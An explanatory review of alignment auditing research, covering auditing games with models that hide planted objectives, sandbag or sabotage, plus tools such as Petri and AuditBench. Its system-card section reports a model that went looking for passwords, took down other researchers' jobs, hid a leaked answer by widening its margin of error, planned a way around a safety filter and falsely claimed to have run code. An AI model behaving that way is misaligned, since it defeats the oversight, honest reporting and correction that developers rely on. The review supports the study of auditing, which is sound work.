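The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents that explained the model's behaviour. A researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. For each feature, they could see the training texts that activated it most. One feature responded to passages about the biases of reward models, and this first clue led directly to the documents.

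An ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query, found the documents just as well as the method did when given the same sentence. A search engine for the training data could therefore have given the winning team the same clue as its white-box tool. Anthropic writes that its researchers were astonished at first, because the method seemed to have extracted knowledge hidden in the model. They tried the search after noticing a simpler explanation, which was that the prompt and the documents were both about an AI with worrying behaviour.

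The researchers then looked for a case where searching the training data would fail. If an auditor sees the model put chocolate in an omelette and searches the data for similar texts to find out why, they get more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, the sparse autoencoder showed that features about reward-model biases were active alongside those about cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and established that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

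This test is better evidence for interpretability than the 90-minute win, because it connects a behaviour to its cause, which a search of the data cannot do. It also tests both what activates a feature and what the feature does. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran it, so it shows that a clue was there, not that an auditor would have found it. They conclude that their work "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

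### What the teams got out of the model by asking

Ordinary questioning quickly showed that the model was odd. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked about it, replied vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavour. When an auditor asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10.

Less ordinary questioning brought auditors closer to the cause. When they began the model's answer as though it came from a private notepad and let the model continue, the text sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding the subject of reward models. The researchers also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because they had trained it to keep the objective secret only when writing as the assistant. The user's side revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples. When the model completed a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4%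 of samples revealed such information.

Even the lower rate could be useful to an auditor who makes many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 70% chance of producing at least one revealing answer (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), though the auditor would still have to recognise it among the rest.

The losing team relied on questioning the model. One commenter on Anthropic's post doubted that this team was as skilled as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules. If so, the game may understate what questioning can achieve. But one of the researchers replied that the invented documents probably made the model easier to question. Even with an empty prompt, the model produced information about reward-model biases 2.4% of the time. The researcher called this an artefact of the training and expected the rate to be near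 zero if the documents had been mixed into the much larger body of text from which the model first learned.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model that anyone can download. They used the same invented documents but a simpler method for the later training. Their model also exploited mistakes it had not practised exploiting.

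The researchers then trained the model more thoroughly to hide its objective, using an automated interrogator that tried many strategies for getting a confession. Afterwards the model hardly ever confessed, even when the interrogator knew the objective. The two techniques that had worked 1.2% and 11.4% of the time on the original model also failed almost completely. The original model's leaks therefore depended on how the red team had trained it, and an auditor shouldn't count on them.

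Sheshadri and colleagues got a more promising result by looking inside the model with a general-purpose sparse autoencoder that had never seen the invented documents. In the original game, the autoencoder had been trained on those documents, which gave the auditors an unusual advantage. Among the 20 most active features, the researchers found one that activated when the model recommended a film for no reason, added needless decimal places or urged people to vote. These behaviors all exploited the supposed mistakes, and the feature also activated on the documents describing those mistakes.

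An auditor might still have overlooked the feature, because in the unaltered Llama model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and its usual label would not have looked suspicious. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and did not run an auditing game. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blue team. They reproduced the model, but nobody has used it to replicate the four teams' result.

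### Adding innocent models

The original game had only one model, and that model had a hidden objective, so a team could not lose by being too suspicious. Real auditors also have to recognize when a model is safe.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

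After 160 hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every model that wasn't sandbagging, and at only 25% for one that was. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging*, a forum post about the study, the team wrote in its report that this sandbagging model was the only one that should be deployed. In a second phase of 80 hours, the team could also train the models. Training them on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagging model it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

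The team's main white-box tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's activations. It did better than reading the models' answers, and correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers. But the harmless habits also triggered it, and the team found it hard to know when to trust its results. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew which models were guilty. They warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

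These auditors had no training data that gave the answer away, and their opponents were trying to fool them. The result is therefore probably more representative of auditing a dishonest developer's model than of finding a fault that arose by accident. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few for statistical conclusions.

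### Three saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic uses Claude to help develop later versions of Claude, so a model that sabotaged that work might make its successors less safe. Anthropic audits new models before releasing them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those audits would catch the simplest kind of saboteur.

Researchers took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had information about Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage the company, sometimes subtly and sometimes with obvious damage. The copies mostly behaved normally on unrelated tasks, and the researchers did not train them to evade an audit. The researchers also included two models that they had not trained to sabotage Anthropic.

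The auditor was Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. An AI agent called Petri first tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations, based on about 700 instructions. It scored each conversation and wrote a report on each model. Bowman had two hours to examine the results, and identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each innocent model.

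Guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but Bowman also found direct examples of sabotage by every guilty model, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but the summaries did not show it. Averaging can hide such evidence. In a hypothetical set of 2,100 conversations, if 10 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores, including those that Petri had rated as bizarre. He did not discover during the game that one model would state its goal if given the beginning of a sentence about its next deployment.

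Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's production audits would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company, but that these audits still need a person. A person was needed partly because both innocent models used for comparison misbehaved more often than the released Sonnet 4.5, perhaps as a result of their extra training. If they had behaved as well as the released model, Petri's average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

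The authors are less confident that auditors would catch other kinds of saboteur. Their models sometimes caused damage in coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. If a model only did slightly worse work, no single conversation would incriminate it, and the auditor would have to compare its average performance with what it could do. Petri was not good at this comparison. A model that recognised the audit as a test might also behave well until it was over.

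The audit is good evidence for keeping a human in the loop, but it provides little evidence about interpretability, because Bowman and Petri judged the models by their actions and written reasoning and did not examine their activations.

### How far the planted faults resemble real ones

Marks says the 2025 model was unrealistic in several ways. Its complicated, multi-stage training made it less coherent than a normal model, and no company would have released it. Most importantly, the training documents practically stated what was wrong with it, and Anthropic acknowledges that auditors can't expect this of real training data.

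Later work suggests that the documents made the game easier. *AuditBench* (2026) introduced a collection of 56 models with planted faults and found that those trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the faulty behaviour.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects whether a hidden quirk can be found. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An AI investigator tried to identify each quirk with the help of a second model trained to describe activations in words. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers passed the quirk on by training a new model on the first one's answers,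 the success rate fell to 16.3%. They got little useful information from sparse autoencoders on any of the models.

Unrealistic training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models in *How to train your model organism*. A simple tool for translating activations into words worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They propose five checks on whether a model with a planted behaviour still resembles a normal one. By their count, Anthropic's 2025 research reported only one of these checks, how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

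Both studies used small models with mostly harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to a large model with a dangerous objective. But the results make it hard to generalise from a tool's success on one model with a planted quirk.

Marks shares this worry and writes that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence about auditing came from model organisms. He suggests testing auditors on released models with faults that arose naturally and that users later discovered, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people. The answer key would be incomplete, though, because it would contain only the faults that somebody had noticed.

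### What a controlled comparison would need

The 2025 game can't show whether sparse autoencoders helped. All three teams with training data won, with or without autoencoders. The losing team lacked the data, the weights and the autoencoders, so any of these, or a difference in skill, could explain its failure. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and presents the game mainly as practice and as a method for others to develop.

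A controlled comparison would randomly assign auditors of similar skill to work with or without the white-box tool. Both groups would have the same time, the same freedom to question the model, and the same training data with a good semantic search, so that the tool isn't credited with what search alone can find. A second comparison, without training data, would show whether the tool helps when auditors have no document that reveals the fault. The auditors would examine many models, some without a planted fault and others with different faults planted by different methods, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as successes.

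Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose half of the auditors succeed without a tool and three-quarters succeed with it. Researchers would need about 58 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At a few days per audit, the experiment would take hundreds of days of expert time.

A commenter on Marks's essay argued that such precision is unnecessary at this stage. They expected most methods to work either nearly always or nearly never on a given model, so they thought researchers should look for tools that obviously help, as semantic search did in the 2025 game. They saw building good test models as the hard part. Marks agreed about the test models but gave more weight to intermediate success rates, and argued that researchers need games they can repeat. If the commenter is right, researchers would need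 only a few audits of each model, but would have to audit many different models.

People are badly suited to either plan. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that a person who knows the answer cannot repeat the same audit, that auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Researchers can restart an AI agent on the same audit as often as they like, adding or removing one tool each time.

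## What changes when AI agents carry out the audit?

An investigator agent is a language model that audits another model, called the target. A program gives the agent instructions and tools, including at least one that sends messages to the target. The agent chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the agent uses the result to choose its next action.

The agent in *AuditBench* records its observations in a research log and keeps a list of behaviours it suspects. Suppose the target praises a mediocre poem. The agent might add flattery to its list, send a much worse poem to see whether the praise continues, and then ask about a business plan to check whether the flattery is limited to poetry. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), it has to cut its list to ten behaviours and submit them as its findings.

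### Anthropic's agents and Petri

In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents. The first, an investigator, played the auditing game that the company had earlier set for four human teams. In one run it used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

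The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a target model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to review.

The investigator's scores may be too high because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used as the test. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that a person would not. A tool may therefore help an agent but not a human auditor, or vice versa.

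The best-known auditing agent is Anthropic's *Petri*, released publicly in October 2025. A person writes short "seed instructions", each describing a situation to test. An auditor model turns each one into a simulated scenario and plays it out with the target model over many messages. A judge model then scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and saw deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and attempts to undermine oversight. The company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, so that targets would be less likely to notice the test.

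### Fifty-six models and 11,648 audits

With AI agents, researchers can run the controlled comparison of tools that was impractical with human auditors. *AuditBench* is the largest attempt so far. Its researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from invented documents that described it, and two from example conversations that showed it. In each pair, the researchers used a weaker method to train one model not to admit the behaviour and a stronger method to train the other.

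The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It worked with chat alone or with chat and one of 12 tools, which gives 13 configurations. The researchers ran 16 audits of each of the 56 models in each configuration, for a total of 11,648. An audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of the investigator's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
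|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with helper | 53.2% |
| Agent starts the target's answer, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many different inputs, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat.

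Of the tools in the table, only honesty steering is a white-box tool. It adds a fixed pattern to the target's activations to make honest answers more likely. The researchers tested four other white-box tools:

- a second kind of steering, based on the activations that accompany confessions
- a sparse autoencoder
- the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they already favour
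- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations

The next table shows how the five white-box tools changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admitting it | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
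| Invented documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

White-box tools therefore helped with only one class of models, and black-box tools with the helper did better even there. The best tool, which has the target continue plain text, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on that class, probably because these models had learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest class, in the last row of the table, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

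A sparse autoencoder did make a clear difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. This model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

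### Why useful evidence often failed to help

The researchers also checked, without an agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

In many runs the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, the agent never tried it. When it could write the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The helper made up for much of this by doing the repetitive work of trying many inputs.

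Other tools gave the agent bad leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's summaries also misled the agent, because Petri's default scenarios mostly offer a model chances to commit sabotage, while the planted behaviours were mostly of other kinds. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them pursued ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help the agent find some behaviours. With them, it found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found an excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

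Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked the target general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave it an impossible problem. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

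The data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38 also saw the evidence and misjudged what it meant. A stronger agent might avoid this mistake. Haiku 4.5 was far from the most capable model available in 2026, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### What the success rates leave out

The agent could make ten guesses and was not penalised for wrong ones, so a success rate of 58% does not mean that 58% of its reports are right. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

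The false-alarm rate matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and that an agent detects 58% of the faulty models but also flags 20% of the sound ones (all of these numbers except the 58% are invented). It would raise 58 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. The human auditors in the sandbagging game had this problem when they suspected every innocent model.

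The planted behaviours may also be weaker than they look. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to use some of the benchmark's models to test an auditing method of their own. They first checked whether 13 of them really behaved as described, using two criteria that they had registered in advance:

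- The model shows its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it.
- It does so more often than the same model without the planted behaviour, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the 13 models met both criteria. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, to promote themselves and to favour Russia. A model that constantly flattered people could still fail the second criterion if the original model flattered them almost as much. If a model failed either criterion, an auditor would have little to find, and a failed audit would reflect the target more than the tool.

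The check does not overturn the main results, because it covered smaller versions of the models, built on Qwen3 14B. The 56 larger models all showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama did. But this is a much weaker standard than the one Kane and colleagues applied, and the models they tested had the same kind of training as the larger models on which the agent did worst. The agent might therefore have failed on some of those larger models because the behaviours were weak rather than well concealed.

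The number of runs can also make the results seem more precise than they are. Each tool had 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours in one base model, and repeating them cannot show whether the tool would work on other behaviours.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

A study from August 2026, *Would this change your answer?*, avoided planted faults altogether. The researchers built an automatic procedure that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models and uses experiments to find its cause:

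1. The target answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge model checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

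In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B about a program with the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model and changed them to "a" and "b". Gemma then made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

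An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and also yields a test question with a known answer, such as "Would renaming the inputs change the model's mistake?" The researchers set the answer to yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and to no if the change was at most 15 points. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by (26 − 1) / 30, or about 83 points, so the answer was yes.

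They then used these questions to score interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and the proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult a tool up to five times. The three tools were an activation oracle, sparse autoencoder features with written labels, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games.

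None of the tools improved the predictions for either target, including when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, without success.

The tools' output contained some information and sometimes corrected a prediction, but it misled the predictor about as often. It usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. For 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause.

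This may explain why the same tools do better on planted faults. In a model trained to have a strange objective, concepts unrelated to the conversation are often active, such as reward-model biases in the middle of a recipe, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. But when Gemma misread the function, the cause was already in the prompt, and concepts such as "maximum" and "minimum" would be active in any model given that prompt.

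In four published cases, a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's strange behaviour, but Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated questions paired with untranslated answers. This finding bears on a common defence of interpretability tools, which is that they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them.

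The negative result has limits. The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Anyone who can question a model can run the experiment directly, so auditors most need interpretability for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. The study did not cover such questions, but the tool's failure on easier ones that researchers can check is a bad sign.

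Training models to answer these questions about their own behaviour worked better. Two Qwen models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on, and did about as well as Opus 4.8. They did not seem to draw on special knowledge of themselves. In a further test, two small models each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that models explain their own answers better than other models do, though that study used larger models and no such training.

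### Choosing what to look for

Petri's sabotage scenarios show how much an agent's findings depend on what somebody told it to test. The method Kane and colleagues were testing also depends on what the auditor chooses to test. They retrain a small part of a model on examples of a bad behaviour and measure how quickly it learns the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it faster, and this difference exposed all seven models that had passed their check. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour but must supply examples of it, so the method cannot find a fault that nobody has thought of.

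*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, an early tool for combining a person's ideas with a language model's output. The person describes in plain language the tests they want, such as sentences that are negative overall but include positive words. A language model writes the tests, the program runs them on the system being audited, and the person marks each result as a pass, a failure or "not sure". A diagram shows which topics the person has covered and where the failures are.

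The researchers first watched how six experts on algorithmic harm worked and turned their strategies into reusable prompts. One expert noticed that a model had judged "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" to be positive. The expert suspected that the model would misjudge any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half, and tested more sentences of that kind.

Six practitioners then used the tool for half an hour each and found 0.83 failures per minute. The language model had written the test for 80% of the failures in one task and 64% in the other. The people supplied most of the direction, creating 27 topics, only two of which overlapped. One person thought of testing arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was nearby. This variety suggests that several auditors would test a wider range of topics than one, though the study had no group without the tool and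 was too small to measure the benefit.

### Checking what the agent reports

Agents have since taken over much more of the work, and a person often sees only their conclusions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with the agents' output. Seventy-one students, most of whom had never tested an AI system for faults, tried to make an AI shopping assistant misbehave. They worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three agents, in random order. One agent suggested messages to send, one flagged possible failures in the replies, and one drafted the report.

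The agents made the students more productive. On average, 14.2% of a student's attempts succeeded with the agents and 4.0% without them. The students also tried more kinds of attack (3.3 instead of 2.5), but they looked for hardly any more kinds of failure. Six of them said the agents' suggestions had narrowed their own ideas.

The students did much less to check the agents' conclusions. The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of them. But the researchers counted only 51 successful attempts, so many of the flags were probably false alarms, as some students complained. The third agent drafted 160 reports, and the students submitted 150 of them unchanged. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

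Earlier experiments found the same over-reliance in people who made decisions with AI advice. Professional auditors given more than 12 minutes would probably be more careful, and the study did not measure how many of the submitted reports were wrong. But a human signature on an agent's report is weak evidence that a person has checked it.

Careful experts also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes trials in which scientists looked for errors planted in research papers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) sets out a similar experiment to test whether agents can help. Machine-learning researchers have an hour to find errors in a paper written by an AI agent, and some of them can question agents that have access to the underlying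 work. The others are not allowed to use any AI tools, so a difference between the groups could come from AI help in general.

Adding more agents is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. The same review cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

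where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, it gives 9 / 4.5 = 2.

People and agents tend to miss different things, which is a better reason to combine them. In another study from the review, agents that assessed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical errors and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Treutlein and colleagues' audit also needed both people and agents, because Petri's summaries left out evidence that Bowman found in its conversations.

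### Deciding on release

Bowman also had to decide what the evidence meant for each model. He wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the three saboteurs. One of the innocent models had given a worrying and clearly false report while monitoring another AI, but he could not find a second clear example, so he treated the report as a reason to investigate further. An agent could apply a fixed rule to such cases, but somebody would still have to choose the rule, and that choice depends on what the model is for. The asthma pattern, for example, was useful to an insurer but dangerous to a hospital.

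Park and colleagues asked four professionals who evaluate AI systems for online shops what they would need before acting on an agent-assisted audit. Besides a list of failures, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding, and whether they could repeat an attack after a fix to see if it still worked. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, and to keep doing so as the agents changed.

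## How do developers and regulators use interpretability today?

Companies that build large language models audit them before release and publish much of the evidence in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. Some of the 2026 cards include evidence from inside the model. Anthropic has used this evidence to repair its training and to judge how much it can trust its tests, but the main release decisions rested on other evidence.

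### Internal evidence and release decisions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes an unusually wide range of internal methods. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features, steering, and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. They also used features to search for trouble during training:

1. They chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress.
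2. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation.
3. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set.
4. A program based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups with a harmless explanation, such as the model reading about deception.
5. People read the most worrying groups.

The grouping matters because the threshold alone would flag many ordinary transcripts. In a hypothetical case where 50 unrelated features each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of those transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

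In one flagged transcript, the task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While the model considered this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The workaround was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in other situations.

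Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed training problems it had found this way. It never used the activations as a direct training signal, a sensible precaution because the model might otherwise learn to misbehave without activating the features. These fixes are the clearest practical benefit of interpretability in the card, but Anthropic does not report how many it made or whether reading the transcripts would have revealed the same problems.

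Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, also includes evidence from inside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, assesses alignment from the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

| Model | Evidence about alignment | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
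| Claude Mythos Preview | Behaviour, written reasoning and internals | Access for selected partners only | The model's hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Behaviour, written reasoning and internals | Alignment risk rated "low" instead of "very low" | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Behaviour and written reasoning | Broad release, with monitoring | Better test results than its predecessor's |

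OpenAI may use evidence from inside its models for other purposes. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a forum commentary, quotes the system card's description of using "probes" to identify refusals in capability tests, but it is unclear from the quoted passage whether these probes read activations.

Interpretability methods played a small part in Anthropic's decision to let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. Anthropic first held a 24-hour review with about a dozen checks. One of them repeated the automated behavioural audit while steering the model away from recognising that it was being tested. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic allowed internal use.

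Early versions then caused a few dozen significant incidents, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords and taking down other researchers' jobs. Anthropic admits it had not known how risky these versions were. Its automated audits could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. Most of the analysis of the model's internals was done after the incidents and helped explain them.

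### A leaked answer and a plausible margin of error

In one incident, an early version of Mythos Preview had to estimate a number without reading the database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

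Anthropic compared each step with the features that were active at the time:

| What the model did | Active features |
|---|---|
| Ran the broad search | None that seemed worrying |
| Saw the answer | Cheating, having privileged information |
| Wrote that its actions were unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Widened the margin of error | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

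The activation verbalizer's descriptions agreed and, for the last step, included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". Anthropic concluded that the search was an accident and that the concealment was deliberate.

The second conclusion hardly needed internal evidence, because the model had written down why it chose the margin. The features contributed more to the first conclusion, and to Anthropic's view that the model treated its excuse as somewhat disingenuous. But the absence of a worrying feature is weak evidence of innocence, since the autoencoder may have no feature for the relevant intention. A feature for privileged information might also be active only because the model was writing about a leaked answer.

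In another incident, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a program, and the model planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. To reconcile the two, Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The same reading might apply to some of the features in the leaked-answer case. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can invent details, so the company gives more weight to ideas that appear repeatedly.

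The researchers got stronger evidence by changing how active a feature was and observing the model's behaviour. In the session where the model searched for passwords, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When they weakened it, the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common.

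Anthropic also tried to find out why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. It had difficulty tracing the changes to particular features, but in some cases it found the responsible training examples by searching the data for key phrases. A simple search of the training data had also matched the more sophisticated tool in the 2025 auditing game.

In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports that the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. By September, an AI investigator was doing much of the transcript reading. It used a natural-language autoencoder to look for differences between the model's internal state and its words in transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. People then reviewed the findings.

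In one chat, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed to have compared two strategies for a computer game by running them, although it had no tool for running code. According to the autoencoder's output, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and the passage was fabricated. A reader can tell from the transcript alone that the claim was false, but the autoencoder's output also suggests that the model was lying rather than confused. Anthropic did not consider any of the investigator's findings a sign of significant misalignment.

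### Tests that a model recognises

Auditors cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model did well in an audit because it recognised the test. Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in Mythos Preview's activations just before the model answered.

The verbalizer indicated that in about 29% of the audit's conversations, the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. In transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. A second detector, a linear probe, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact rates are uncertain.

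The researchers then suppressed the patterns associated with recognising tests and repeated the audit on an early version of the model. It became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. Anthropic cites the modest rate of hidden awareness of being tested as one reason to trust its assessment of the model. This is the best use of interpretability in these cards, because nobody could have learned the same thing by reading the model's answers.

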